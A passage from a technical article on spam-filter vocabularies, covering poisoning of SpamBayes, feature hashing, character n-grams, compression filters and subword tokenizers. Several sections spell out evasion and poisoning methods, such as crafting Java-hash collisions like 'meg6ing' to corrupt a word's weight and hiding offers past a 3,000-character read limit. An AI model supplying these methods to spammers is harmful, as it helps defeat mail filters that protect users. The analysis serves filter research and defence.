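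They tried two defences. The more successful one measures the harm each new message does. The program trains small filters with and without the message, compares their mistakes on 50 other messages, and rejects the new one if it makes the results much worse. It rejected every dictionary message and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't detect the selective attack, because that attack affects a message that hasn't arrived yet. The other defence adjusts the score thresholds to the latest training data. SpamBayes then stopped labelling ham as spam, but it marked nearly all spam as "unsure", which leaves the user to sort it.

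Attacks like these may have been rare in practice. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) pointed out that researchers had published a very similar attack in 2004, and that he hadn't seen spammers using it. Most spammers want their own mail delivered and gain nothing directly when a filter blocks someone else's. Mistakes can have the same effect on a small scale. At VHA, a user accidentally reported legitimate mail as spam, and the filter then blocked the follow-up messages.

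### Fixed, rebuilt and growing vocabularies

A designer can freeze the vocabulary after training, rebuild it at regular intervals, or add words continuously. In the table, a fixed filter's weights are assumed to be frozen too.

| | Fixed | Rebuilt at intervals | Growing continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Constant | Depends on the cap applied at each rebuild | Rises until expiry removes old entries |
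| Delay before a new spelling counts | Until someone replaces the filter | Until the next rebuild, if the spelling meets the minimum count | Until someone labels enough messages containing it |
| Junk words | Cannot enter | A minimum count removes strings that don't recur | Enter at once and stay until they expire |
| Poisoned training mail | No effect after training | Takes effect at the next rebuild, which leaves time to check the reports | Can take effect with the next message |

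A minimum count doesn't protect a rebuilt vocabulary against the dictionary attack, because the attack repeats every word 101 times. Checking reports by hand does help, and VHA's administrators chose to do this to keep users' errors from corrupting the dictionary. Blosser and Josephsen also mention a large Australian internet provider that used a shared Bogofilter dictionary for 150,000 mailboxes. Its staff trained the dictionary on 100 to 300 uncertain messages a week, without any reports from users, and the provider believed the filter was about 95% effective.

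SpamAssassin and Rspamd can both run with a growing vocabulary. Gmail combines blocking with warnings that a message may be phishing. According to Google's slides from 2019, it shows these warnings because only the recipient has the context to judge some of the more sophisticated phishing messages.

Updating the dictionary faster shortens the time during which a new spelling gets past the filter, but it leaves less time to check what the filter is learning. It also doesn't help with a spelling that occurs only once. If nearly every message contains a different version of "prize", the dictionary will fill up with spellings that never appear again.

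## Does feature hashing, which stores no dictionary, stop misspellings?

A filter needs a dictionary only to look up each word's weight. Feature hashing, also known as the hashing trick, calculates the weight's position from the word's letters, so the filter doesn't have to store the word. The list of weights never grows, and every possible string has a weight, including a spelling that occurs only once. Hashing therefore solves most of the memory problem. It helps less with misspellings, because the weight a new spelling gets on its first appearance is unrelated to the word it disguises.

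### Calculating a position

A hash function turns any string into a whole number that looks random but is always the same for the same string. Java's built-in hash function starts at zero and goes through the word character by character, multiplying the running total by 31 and adding the character's numerical code. The result for "prize" is 106,935,314. A filter with 262,144 weights divides this by 262,144 and uses the remainder, 242,706, as the word's bucket, which is its position in the list of weights. The bucket for "pr1ze" is 188,890.

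There are far more strings than buckets, so some words end up in the same bucket, which is called a collision. Ordinary dictionary software often uses hash functions too, but it keeps the strings so that it can tell colliding words apart. Feature hashing doesn't keep them, so colliding words share a weight.

Before the idea was applied to text, Moody (1989) used it in *Fast Learning in Multi-Resolution Hierarchies* to learn numerical functions, such as one that predicts a chaotic series from four earlier values. The method lays a grid over all possible inputs and learns a value for each grid point. The finest grid had 17,850,625 points, most of them nowhere near any data, so Moody hashed them into a table of 4,096 values. He left the collisions unresolved, called the resulting error "collision noise" and thought this was the most likely reason accuracy levelled off as the training data grew.

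In *Hashing Representations for Machine Learning*, a page on the history of feature hashing, John Langford, who helped develop the method for text, names the spam filter CRM114 as the closest earlier work. To make classifiers small enough for mobile phones, Ganchev and Dredze (2008) replaced the dictionary, which they call an alphabet, with Java's hash function in *Small Statistical Models by Random Feature Mixing*. Shi, Petterson and colleagues (2009) worked out limits on the error that hashing causes in *Hash Kernels for Structured Data*, and also applied the method to strings and graphs. In *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, published the same year, Kilian Weinberger and four colleagues at Yahoo added a second hash function.

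The first function, h, gives a word its bucket. The second, ξ, gives it a sign, +1 or −1, with equal probability. The program starts with a row of zeros, and for each token it adds the word's sign to the word's bucket. Suppose a filter with six buckets, numbered from 0, receives the message "Claim your free, free prize". The buckets and signs below are made up:

| Word | Count | Bucket h | Sign ξ | Effect on the row |
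|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 1 | 4 | +1 | +1 in bucket 4 |
| your | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 in bucket 1 |
| free | 2 | 4 | −1 | −2 in bucket 4 |
| prize | 1 | 2 | +1 | +1 in bucket 2 |

The result is (0, −1, 1, 0, −1, 0). Without signs, it would be (0, 1, 1, 0, 3, 0). In symbols, if xⱼ is the count of word j, the number in bucket k is

φₖ(x) = Σ ξ(j)·xⱼ, summed over all words j with h(j) = k

A linear classifier then learns one weight per bucket, v, and uses it as before. The effective weight of word j is ξ(j) times the weight of its bucket. "Claim" and "free" collide with opposite signs here, so their effective weights are equal in size but opposite in sign, even though both words suggest spam. With millions of buckets, two particular words rarely share a bucket.

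### Why the errors cancel on average

The second function makes it possible to prove that hashing introduces no systematic error into the inner product of two rows. To calculate an inner product, a program multiplies the two numbers at each position and adds up the results. A linear classifier's score is an inner product of counts and weights, plus a constant. Some learning algorithms, including the support vector machine, need only the labels of the training messages and the inner products between those messages.

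Take two messages with word counts x and x′. After hashing, their inner product is

⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ξ(i)·ξ(j)·xᵢ·x′ⱼ·[h(i) = h(j)]

where the square bracket is 1 if words i and j share a bucket and 0 if they don't. When i and j are the same word, the bracket is 1 and the two signs multiply to +1, so the term is xᵢx′ᵢ. When they are different words, their signs multiply to +1 half the time and to −1 the other half, so the term averages zero. Only the matching terms survive:

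E⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ = Σᵢ xᵢx′ᵢ

This is the inner product without hashing. The proof in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* goes on to the variance, which measures how far the result typically strays from its average:

σ² = (1/m) · Σ (xᵢ²x′ⱼ² + xᵢx′ᵢxⱼx′ⱼ), summed over all pairs of different words i and j

The factor 1/m is the probability that two different words share one of the m buckets. Quadrupling the number of buckets halves the typical error.

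Two messages of 200 different words each, with no word in common, should have an inner product of 0. With 2¹⁸ (262,144) buckets, the signed version gives 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.39. The unsigned version gives about 0.15 on average, so it makes unrelated messages look slightly alike. Both errors are tiny compared with 200, the inner product of each message with itself.

The Yahoo researchers also wanted to show that large errors are extremely unlikely, but their first attempt was wrong. According to Theorem 3 of the published paper, splitting each word into enough weaker copies could make the probability of error arbitrarily small without adding any buckets. This contradicted an earlier result by Noga Alon that the number of dimensions must grow with the logarithm of the number of points to preserve the distances between them. Tamás Sarlós and Ravi Kumar wrote up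 the errors and suggested a new proof, and the corrected paper includes their account in an appendix.

The corrected theorem guarantees that a message's squared length stays within a fraction ε of its true value with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. It requires

m ≥ 72·log(1/δ)/ε²

and it also requires that no single word make up more than a very small part of the message. For an error of at most 10% with 98% probability, the first condition means about 33,000 buckets, which any spam filter can afford. But the second is very strict. If every word occurs once, the message needs more than two million different words to satisfy it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary email.

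The variance formula has no such condition and gives a good guarantee on its own. For a message of 200 different words and 2¹⁸ buckets, the squared length has a standard deviation of about 0.3%. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average, the chance of a 10% error is below one in 1,000.

These probabilities refer to a random choice of hash functions. A filter's functions are chosen once and then kept, so any collisions are permanent, and someone who knows the functions can find the collisions.

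### How much accuracy collisions cost

Ganchev and Dredze tested hashing on 13 tasks, each with two classes and about 2,000 documents. Four tasks used Amazon reviews, three used newsgroup posts, three used Reuters articles and three used spam. The features were words and, for the reviews, word pairs. They ran four learning algorithms on every task, without the second hash function. A typical task, separating favourable from hostile reviews of kitchen appliances, had about 93,600 features. The strings took 1.3 MB and the weights less than 0.37 MB, so dropping the strings saved over 78% of the memory.

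With as many buckets as features, the algorithms kept between 99.3% and slightly more than 100% of their original performance, even though collisions were common. With that many buckets, a random hash function leaves about 37% of them empty, and about 63% of the features share a bucket with another feature.

Shrinking the list of weights further lowered performance modestly. Halving it reduced accuracy on the kitchen reviews by 2%. With a tenth as many weights, the algorithms kept between 96.7% and 97.4% of their performance across all the tasks. One of the Reuters tasks did noticeably worse than the rest, which Ganchev and Dredze attributed to its small number of features.

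Collisions do little damage partly because most features in a collection are rare. When a rare word shares a bucket with a common one, the bucket's weight comes almost entirely from the common word, so the filter gets only the rare one wrong. Words in a message also often provide overlapping evidence. A message that contains "free" often contains "prize" too, so the filter can still classify it correctly when a collision distorts the weight of one of them.

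Langford's blog post *Eliminating the Birthday Paradox for Universal Features* quantifies the second reason. To have a fair chance of avoiding every collision among 100,000 words, a filter would need around 10 billion buckets. If the filter instead enters each word twice, once unchanged and once with an extra symbol, each word has two weights and is lost only if both copies collide. With m words and n buckets, the probability of losing at least one word is then about 4m³/n², which is 0.4 for 100,000 words and 100 million buckets. With four or more copies, about 10 million buckets should be enough.

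Spam with disguised words has less of this redundancy, because a spammer who writes "fr3e pr1ze" has already removed "free" and "prize", which could have substituted for each other.

### The tests at Yahoo

The Yahoo researchers had 3.2 million emails, collected over 14 days, which 433,167 users had labelled as spam or legitimate. The emails contained 40 million distinct words, about 14 times as many as in the 1.8 billion tokens of English tweets, partly because they were in many languages. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the first ten days and tested it on the last four, setting the threshold so that it misclassified 1% of legitimate emails.

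They compared each table size with a baseline of 2²⁶ buckets. The agreement under which they got the data barred them from publishing absolute error rates, so all the results are relative. The middle columns of the table assume 40 million words, four bytes per weight and a hash function that spreads words evenly:

| Buckets | Memory for weights | Words per bucket | Empty buckets | Result against the baseline |
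|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁸ (262,144) | 1 MB | 153 | 0% | 8% worse |
| 2²⁰ (1,048,576) | 4 MB | 38 | 0% | Within 3% |
| 2²² (4,194,304) | 17 MB | 9.5 | 0.007% | About equal |
| 2²⁶ (67,108,864) | 268 MB | 0.6 | 55% | Baseline |

Attenberg and colleagues describe the 8% as a reduction in performance. Their graphs plot the spam that got through, so the figure probably means that the smallest filter missed 108 spam messages for every 100 the baseline missed. Either way, the loss is small for a filter with an average of 153 words per weight. A dictionary of all 40 million words would take about 1.1 GB at 28 bytes per entry.

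Right after the result for 2²⁰ buckets, the article states that a list of weights 0.6% of the full size performs approximately as well as the full list. But that percentage matches the table of 2¹⁸ buckets, which is 0.66% of 40 million and performed 8% worse than the baseline. The table of 2²⁰ buckets, which came within 3% of the baseline, is 2.6% of 40 million.

About 45% of the words in the baseline share a bucket, because its 2²⁶ buckets are only 1.7 times the number of words. The researchers treated it as equivalent to a filter without hashing, saying that 2²⁶ "far exceeds" the number of words. Still, the filter did no worse with 2²² buckets, where nearly all words share one, so removing the baseline's collisions would probably have gained very little.

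### A filter for every user

People disagree about what spam is. Attenberg and colleagues imagine a user called Barney who likes emails containing "viagra", although most people don't. A separate filter would suit Barney, but most users label too few messages to train one. Separate filters for 400,000 users, each with a weight for every one of 40 million words, would also need 16 trillion weights, or 64 terabytes.

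Hashing can fit the shared weights and every recipient's personal weights into one table. The program enters each word of a message twice, once unchanged and once with the recipient's identifier attached, so "viagra" in a message to Barney is entered as both "viagra" and "BARNEY_viagra". It hashes both into the same list of buckets. Training gives "viagra" a weight based on everyone's labels and "BARNEY_viagra" a weight that corrects the shared one for Barney.

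With 2²² buckets, a table of 17 MB, users had 30% less spam in their inboxes than with the baseline. Most of the 16 trillion combinations of user and word never occur, because a user such as Barney receives only a few thousand different words. If the average email had 100 different words, 3.2 million emails would produce at most 320 million personal features, or an average of 76 per bucket.

Users who had labelled many messages gained the most, with up to 65% less spam. Those who had labelled none still got almost 20% less, although the personal half of their score could contain only noise from other people's features. The researchers attribute this to the personal weights absorbing unusual opinions, which leaves the shared weights to record what most users agree on. In smaller tables, the noise outweighed this benefit, and active users gained at the expense of the others.

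Attenberg and colleagues also examined what happens when some users give false labels. They used a public collection of 75,419 emails from one mail server and randomly set all the labels for 20% or 40% of the recipients. Both the shared filter and the combined one got worse, and both needed more buckets to approach their best performance. With enough buckets, the combined filter clearly did better than the shared one.

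They argue that random labels are harder to deal with than deliberately reversed ones, because a personal filter could learn to undo the reversal. That is true for the dishonest user's own mail, but other users face a different danger. Random labels are equally likely to mark ham as spam or spam as ham, and they are spread over all kinds of mail. The experiment didn't test a spammer who opens a thousand accounts and reports one campaign as legitimate, which would push the shared weights of the campaign's words in one direction.

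### What a misspelled word gets

Attenberg and colleagues recommend hashing partly because it needs no cap on vocabulary size, so rare spellings such as "viogra" still get a weight. The other Yahoo paper also argues that "infrequent but class-indicative tokens get a chance to contribute" to the decision.

The argument is correct but incomplete. In the earlier example with random single edits of "prize", removing the minimum count raised the share of disguised words that the filter recognised from 25% to 97%. A hashed filter has no minimum count, and it has no dictionary to grow. A dictionary that uses 28 bytes per entry can hold about 600,000 words in 17 MB, or 1.5% of those in the Yahoo mail. A hashed filter can hold 4.2 million weights in the same memory, and every word is assigned to one, which it may share with other words.

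How well the filter learns a spelling depends on the other words in its bucket. At 2²² buckets, "pr1ze" would share a bucket with nine or ten other words, but most of them would have occurred only once or twice. If "pr1ze" has occurred 27 times, the messages containing it largely determine the bucket's weight, whereas a spelling that has occurred once is only one of several influences on the weight.

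But hashing doesn't help with a spelling that the filter has never trained on. The toy filter skipped "pr1ze" and gave "Claim your free pr1ze" a score of 0.1. A hashed filter instead adds or subtracts the weight of the word's bucket, 188,890, depending on the word's sign. If that weight is zero, the score is still 0.1. If "meeting", with its weight of −1.5, shares the bucket, the score becomes −1.4 when the two words have the same sign and 1.6 when they have opposite signs. Averaged over all possible hash functions, the misspelling contributes zero, the same as an unseen word in a dictionary filter.

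Hashing usually makes little difference. Suppose 10,000 words have weights large enough to matter. With 2²² buckets, the chance that a new spelling shares a bucket with one of them is about 0.24%, and with 2¹⁸ it is nearly 4%. In the 2²⁶ baseline, a new spelling has a 55% chance of falling into an empty bucket. Misspelling a word therefore doesn't hurt the spammer and occasionally helps.

Attenberg and colleagues point out that the filter learns its weights with collisions already present, so it is unlikely to give a large weight to a bucket that mixes words typical of spam with words typical of legitimate mail. This protects words in the training mail from the effects of collisions. But if "pr1ze" first appears after training, the filter has not adjusted its weights for that word's collision.

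Moody described the underlying limitation twenty years earlier, when he wrote that a random mapping does not preserve neighbourhoods. People can see that "pr1ze" is nearly "prize", but the two words' buckets are no more closely related than those of any other pair. Java's hash function does keep some order, so "prizf" would fall one bucket after "prize", but that doesn't help because neighbouring buckets have independent weights.

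Neither Yahoo paper contains an experiment on misspellings. The results show how little is lost when words share weights, but every version compared, including the baseline, gave all 40 million words a weight, so the results can't show how much keeping the rare words helps. Measuring that would have required running a hashed filter against a capped dictionary of the same memory and counting how much of the spam with disguised words each one caught. The last four days of mail must have contained new misspellings, but the published figures average over all spam. Experience with other filters gives no clear prediction, since their developers came to different conclusions about words seen only once.

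Hashing also removes one defence. A filter with a dictionary can detect that "pr1ze" is missing from it, then look up a simpler form, as Graham's did, or learn a weight for the unknown symbol. A hashed filter has no list of known words, so it can't distinguish a new spelling from an old one. A reader's comment under *Eliminating the Birthday Paradox for Universal Features* describes a compromise. The program calculates a longer hash, uses half of it to find the position and stores the other half, four bytes, next to the weight. If the stored half doesn't match, the word is almost certainly new. But such a table needs a separate entry for each word, so it fills up like any other dictionary.

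Random junk words harm a hashed filter less than a growing dictionary because they can't use up memory or push out useful entries, but they do disturb the weights. The 341,700 junk words from Graham-Cumming's experiment would land in about 8% of the buckets in a table of 2²², and each would move the weight of every word that shares its bucket towards spam or ham, depending on the signs. The filter also can't expire old entries, because it keeps no record of which words each weight stands for. An old spelling therefore keeps its weight until later mail containing other words from the same bucket changes it, which makes the spelling harder for a spammer to reuse.

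### Collisions on purpose

Attenberg and colleagues compare a collision to a word with two meanings, like "lie", and say a hash function is much less likely to merge two important words than English is. The comparison assumes that words collide by accident. A spammer could look for collisions deliberately, because the researchers and the popular software libraries use hash functions that anyone can download.

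With Java's function, this can be done by hand. Each step multiplies the running hash by 31 before adding the next character's code, so raising one character's code by 2 and lowering the next one's by 62 leaves the result unchanged. Changing the "et" in "meeting" to "g6" therefore gives "meg6ing", which has the same hash. The two words share a bucket however many buckets there are, and if the filter derives its signs from that hash, they share a sign as well.

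A spammer could add "meg6ing" to a message to get the benefit of a good word, but "meeting" would work just as well and look less odd. The trick is more useful for poisoning the filter. If users report spam containing "meg6ing", the filter learns to treat "meeting" as a sign of spam, and an administrator who reads the reports won't find "meeting" in them.

Spammers would gain more from a readable misspelling of "prize" that shares a bucket with a good word. They can have a computer search for one by hashing all the variants and comparing the buckets. Suppose the spammer knows 1,000 good words, each in its own bucket, and the filter has 2²² buckets. About nine of the roughly 37,000 spellings two edits away from "prize" should land in one of those buckets, and four or five of the nine should also have the right sign. With 2²⁰ buckets, about 18 spellings should match in both bucket and sign.

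A search like this improves an existing attack only slightly, because any misspelling of "prize" already removes that word's weight. The collision adds the effect of one good word, which the spammer could also get by typing the good word. The search might be worth the trouble in very short messages. If a spammer keeps using the same few spellings, the filter will learn them from the reports.

Python's developers discussed the same weakness in 2012, worried that attackers could slow down a web server by sending it thousands of colliding strings. On their bug tracker, ReneSac (2012) wrote that collisions had always been trivial to generate for fast hash functions such as MurmurHash, whose designers never meant to prevent them. The usual defence is a secret seed, a number that changes the function's results. *breaking murmur hash flooding dos reloaded* (2012) explains that picking a function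 at random from a suitable family limits the probability of a collision.

MurmurHash is unsuitable for keeping the buckets secret, because cryptographers found strings that collide under every seed. Those strings are gibberish, so they are more dangerous to a web server than to a spam filter, where a person has to read the message. Still, a designer who wants secret buckets should choose a function built for that purpose. Changing the seed later moves every word to a new bucket, so the filter has to relearn all its weights.

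An attacker may be able to learn about secret hash functions by querying the system. *Tricking the Hashing Trick* (Cohen, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on CountSketch, a relative of feature hashing that keeps several hashed tables side by side. The attacker submits rows that combine one chosen word with random noise and observes whether the system reports the word as prominent. When it does, the noise is slightly more likely to have pushed the word's buckets upwards. The attacker then adds up the noise from those rows and subtracts the noise from the others. The resulting row doesn't contain the word, but the system still reports the word as prominent. The number of queries needed grows only with the square of the number of tables, and the attack works against any method of reading the tables that is accurate on ordinary input.

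This result matters for systems that answer such questions, but it doesn't transfer easily to email, because a mail service doesn't report which words it found prominent. Cohen and colleagues also note that their noise has to involve more entries than the tables have positions, and that CountSketch withstands inputs with few enough entries. An email with several hundred different words has far too few entries to meet that requirement for a table of four million buckets.

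Yahoo's method of entering each word twice, once as itself and once with the recipient's identifier attached, accidentally offers some protection. A spammer who knows the hash function can work out the bucket for "pr1ze", but not for "BARNEY_pr1ze" without knowing the identifier the service uses for Barney. If a misspelling shares a bucket with a harmless word in the shared half of the score, it will still fall into a different arbitrary bucket for each recipient in the personal half.

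### Weights without words

When a filter with a dictionary blocks a legitimate message, an administrator can list the words that counted against it and see, for example, that a mistaken report gave a supplier's name a high spam weight. A hashed filter can still show the weight of each word in a message by hashing the word and looking it up. But nobody can read the strongest clues from the table, because it holds only numbers, and several words share each number. If the weight for a supplier's name is wrong, a different word may be the cause.

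A designer can save a list of words for inspection, but that brings back the dictionary. Stanford DAWN's *Sketching Classifiers with Limited Memory* (2018) describes a smaller addition, a short list of the features with the largest weights, stored alongside the hashed weights. People most want to see these features, and collisions would damage them most. On several real datasets, this method was consistently more accurate than plain feature hashing with the same total memory. In a spam filter, it would give "prize" its own weight, safe from collisions, but a new spelling would still start in an ordinary bucket.

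### Hashing in current software

Vowpal Wabbit, the fast learning program that Langford started and the Yahoo researchers used for their tests, uses feature hashing as its standard representation, with 2¹⁸ buckets by default. scikit-learn offers hashing as an alternative to its dictionary. It uses 2²⁰ buckets by default and gives each word a plus or minus sign. Both libraries use MurmurHash. They suit filters that learn from a continuous stream of mail, because they can process each message as it arrives without first scanning the whole collection to build a vocabulary.

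Neural networks use hashing to shrink their embedding tables. Search, advertising and recommendation services have to represent data such as product numbers. *Unified Embedding* (2023) puts the number of different products sold online at tens of billions, too many for a table with one row each. Hashing assigns every product to one of a limited number of rows.

Collisions are more of a problem here, because the network treats two products with the same row as identical. Hash embeddings, which Svenstrup and colleagues introduced in 2017, give each item several rows and combine them in a weighted sum. Two items may share one row but are very unlikely to share all of them. Another method looks the item up in several separate tables and joins the results.

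For text, a table of 2¹⁸ rows with 300 numbers each would take about 315 MB, compared with 3.4 GB for a table with one row for each word in the English tweets. Assigning several rows to each word would almost always distinguish "prize" from "meeting". But when "pr1ze" first appears, all of its rows contain numbers that the network either learned from other words or never trained.

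## Do word pieces, characters or bytes remove the weakness?

A hash function turns each whole word into a single number, so "pr1ze" and "prize" get unrelated positions. A filter that breaks words into smaller units can connect the two spellings through the units they share. The amount of evidence that remains after a misspelling depends on the kind of unit and on where the spammer changes the word.

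### Overlapping runs of characters

A character n-gram is a run of n consecutive characters used as a feature. If "<" and ">" mark the beginning and end of a word, "prize" has five three-character n-grams: "<pr", "pri", "riz", "ize" and "ze>". The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* splits "where" the same way.

Suppose the toy filter stores weights for these n-grams instead of whole words and divides the 2.1 points of "prize" equally among them, so that each is worth 0.42. If n-grams it has never seen count for nothing, "Claim your free prize" and its disguised versions score as follows:

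| Spelling | Surviving n-grams of "prize" | Score with n-grams | Score with a word dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | all five | 2.20 | 2.2 |
| prizze | <pr, pri, riz, ze> | 1.78 | 0.1 |
| pr1ze | <pr, ze> | 0.94 | 0.1 |
| przie | <pr | 0.52 | 0.1 |

Each of the 295 single-character edits of "prize" leaves at least one of the five n-grams intact, and about three stay intact on average. If the weight of "free" is divided in the same way, the message with two disguised words, "Claim your fr3e pr1ze", scores 0.04 and barely counts as spam. The filter with a word dictionary gave it −1.1.

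A longer word keeps a larger share of its n-grams when it is misspelled. Replacing one letter breaks at most three n-grams, so "ref1nancing" keeps eight of the eleven in "refinancing". In a short word like "prize", replacing the second and fourth letters breaks all five.

The n-grams also occur in harmless words. "Authorize" contains "riz", "ize" and "ze>", so with equal weights it would add 1.26 points to a legitimate message. Training can correct this by giving negative weights to other parts of "authorize", or by giving more weight to n-grams that are rare in legitimate messages. But the more a filter relies on one or two n-grams, the more a spammer gains by altering them.

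Four-character n-grams are less ambiguous but easier to break. Changing "prize" to "pr1ze" alters all four of the word's n-grams.

### Tests on real mail

Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, in *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching*, borrowed their method from biology, where programs match mutated genes. They list the 25 most common variants of "Viagra" in a public spam collection, including "Viaagrra", "V|agra" and "Vi graa", and mention hundreds of others. They also note that spammers can run words together. A dictionary of 100,000 words would need up to 10 billion more entries to cover every joined pair, but "freeprize" still contains four of the five n-grams of "prize".

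Their filter used runs of two to seven characters. For each run, it added a copy without the second character. "Riz" and "r1z" both become "rz", so the filter can match them despite the digit.

Sculley and colleagues entered four versions of their filter in the 2006 spam filter tests of TREC, a yearly evaluation of search and filtering methods. TREC's main measure is the chance that a filter scores a random legitimate message as more likely to be spam than a random spam message. On the public English mail, their filters had a rate of 0.04% to 0.06%, compared with about 0.3% for the median entry. On one of the private collections, they did no better than the median. Their results on Chinese mail were excellent, but so many other filters did well there that the team suspected a flaw in the collection.

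A year later, Sculley and Wachman used plain four-character runs with a support vector machine in *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*. They had found that gaps and wildcards no longer helped with this algorithm. The table shows results for the 75,419 messages in the public collection that Attenberg and colleagues also used. SpamProbe is an open-source filter that works with words.

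| | Four-character runs | SpamProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Labels after every message | 0.009% to 0.010% | 0.062% |
| Labels for the first 10,000 messages only | 0.021% to 0.023% | 0.137% |

The filters also used different learning algorithms, so the sixfold difference can't be attributed to the features alone, but Sculley and Wachman cite earlier tests in which four-character runs clearly beat words. Cutting off the labels roughly doubled the error for both kinds of filter, which suggests that character runs lower the error rate but don't stop a filter from going out of date.

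### Filters based on data compression

Compression programs save space by predicting which character comes next. The better the prediction, the fewer bits the program needs to store the character. To make a spam filter, the designer trains one compression model on spam and another on ham, then checks which would store a new message in fewer bits. The difference can serve as a score:

score = Σ log₂ [P(next character | spam model) / P(next character | ham model)]

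Like the toy filter's score, this is a sum, but it has one term for each character instead of one for each word.

Bratko, Cormack and colleagues (2006), in *Spam Filtering Using Statistical Data Compression Models*, tested two such methods. One of them, prediction by partial matching, predicts each character from the six before it, using counts of what followed those six in the training mail. If that sequence never occurred, it tries the last five characters, then four, and so on. It always reserves a little probability for characters it has not seen after a given sequence, so no spelling gets a probability of zero.

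Suppose "z" follows "pri" half the time in spam and 5% of the time in ham. The "z" in "prize" then adds log₂(0.5/0.05), or about 3.3, to the score. A spammer who writes "prizze" doesn't avoid this, because the first "z" still follows "pri". In "pr1ze", the "z" no longer follows "pri", and the "1" adds almost nothing because both models give it a similarly low probability. But training the spam model on a single "pr1ze" also gives it some evidence about "pr1zes" and "pr1zze", which a word dictionary would have to learn separately.

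The two compression filters missed 1.2% and 1.8% of the spam in a public collection of 92,189 messages when they misclassified 0.1% of legitimate mail, while six established open-source filters missed 2.6% to 6.9%. Cormack (2006) also singled out compression as particularly promising in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, a report on tests of 53 filters. However, when only 0.01% of legitimate mail in the 92,189-message collection could be misclassified, SpamAssassin missed less spam than either compression filter, and Bogofilter did better than both on another collection at 0.1%.

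Spelling does not explain all of the compression filters' success. Bratko and colleagues also tested them on two collections in which numbers replaced all the words to protect people's privacy, and the filters still beat nearly all the others. The researchers think this is because the filters take account of the surrounding text, so they can learn phrases.

In a more direct test of disguises, the researchers replaced random characters in 6,034 messages with other letters, digits or punctuation marks. When they replaced 20% of the characters, the messages were practically illegible, and only about a third of five-letter words would have stayed intact (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The compression filters still performed respectably, and their advantage over Bogofilter was greatest when no headers were available. But the filters also trained on altered messages, and the changes were random. A spammer who targets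 the most telling words could do more damage with fewer changes.

### What n-grams cost to store

A dictionary of character n-grams has a maximum size, unlike a dictionary of words. Twenty-six letters and one boundary mark allow at most 27³, or 19,683, three-character n-grams. More training mail cannot raise that limit, but adding capitals, digits and punctuation does.

The limit on the number of different longer runs is too high to be of much use. A four-character run can be any four bytes, so 2³², or about 4.3 billion, are possible. Sculley and Wachman found 3,700,809 different ones in their collection, although they read only the first 3,000 characters of each message. That is more than the number of word types in 1.8 billion tokens of English tweets. *Spam Detection Using Character N-Grams* also notes that the method needs far more features than a bag of words.

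The limit of 3,000 characters came from the 2006 tests, in which two of the filters ran out of memory when they read up to 200,000 characters per message. Reading only the beginning of each message solved this and also improved the results, reducing one filter's error from 0.062% to 0.040%. However, a spammer who knows the limit can fill the first 3,000 characters with hidden formatting code and put the offer after it.

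Compression models need even more space. The 2006 experiments allowed 800 MB for one method and 2 GB for the other. Bratko, Filipič and Zupan, in *Towards Practical PPM Spam Filtering*, reduced memory use to 410 MB after training on 92,189 messages, but still considered memory the main obstacle to practical use. At 15 bytes per entry, 410 MB holds about 27 million entries. They also built a version that kept the model on disk. On a smaller collection, it needed only 9 MB of memory but processed 3.2 messages a second instead of 108.

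Hashing puts a firm limit on storage, and Sculley and Wachman planned to try it at Cormack's suggestion. The best-known system to combine hashing with character n-grams is fastText, which Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues developed at Facebook and described in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (2016). It represents a word as the sum of the embeddings of its n-grams, which are three to six characters long, and hashes those n-grams into two million buckets. With 300 numbers per bucket, the table takes up 2.4 GB regardless of how much text fastText is trained on. The system also keeps a dictionary of whole words that occur at least five times. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) says the n-grams are hashed because of the memory they require.

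In fastText, an unseen word gets the sum of the vectors for its character n-grams, which are three to six characters long, counting word-boundary markers. The misspelling "prizze" shares 7 of the 14 n-grams in "prize", while "pr1ze" shares only 2, because the other 12 contain the "i".

Bojanowski and colleagues tested whether words with similar embeddings were also words that human raters judged to be similar. For rare English words, n-grams increased the correlation with the ratings from 43 to 47 out of 100. For common English words, they made no real difference. The tests used correctly spelled words, so they don't measure how well n-grams work against disguised ones.

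### Vocabularies of word pieces

BERT and most large language models use a subword vocabulary, a fixed list of word pieces from which they can assemble any word. The most common way to build one is byte-pair encoding, which started as a compression method in 1994. It begins with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in the training text, adds the combined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats.

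Take a tiny training text in which "prize" occurs five times, "size" four times, "pride" three times and "zero" twice:

| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New piece | Split of "prize" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | | p, r, i, z, e |
| 1 | z + e | 11 | ze | p, r, i, ze |
| 2 | i + ze | 9 | ize | p, r, ize |
| 3 | p + r | 8 | pr | pr, ize |
| 4 | pr + ize | 5 | prize | prize |

After four steps, the vocabulary contains the eight letters in the text and four combinations, twelve pieces in all. The designer decides when to stop. More training text can change which pieces are included but not how many, so the table no longer grows according to Heaps' law. A spammer can't fill it with random strings either, because each string becomes a longer sequence of existing pieces.

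Two other methods produce similar lists. WordPiece, which BERT uses, is usually described as dividing the count of each pair by the counts of its two parts. This favours pieces that rarely occur apart, so "pr" and "ro" would come before "ze" in the example. To split a word, WordPiece takes the longest piece that matches the beginning, then the longest that matches what is left. A unigram tokenizer instead starts with a long list of candidates, gives each a probability, and removes those that contribute least until the list is short enough. It then splits each word in the most probable way.

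None of these methods guarantees that every character is in the vocabulary. If a spammer uses a rare look-alike character, WordPiece may replace the entire word with the unknown symbol. Many newer systems avoid this by starting from the 256 possible bytes, which can encode any character.

### How a misspelling breaks a piece

To split a new word, byte-pair encoding starts with the word's characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Prizze" becomes "pr", "i", "z" and "ze". If the vocabulary also has the ten digits, "pr1ze" becomes "pr", "1" and "ze". All of these pieces are in the vocabulary, but neither word still contains the piece "prize".

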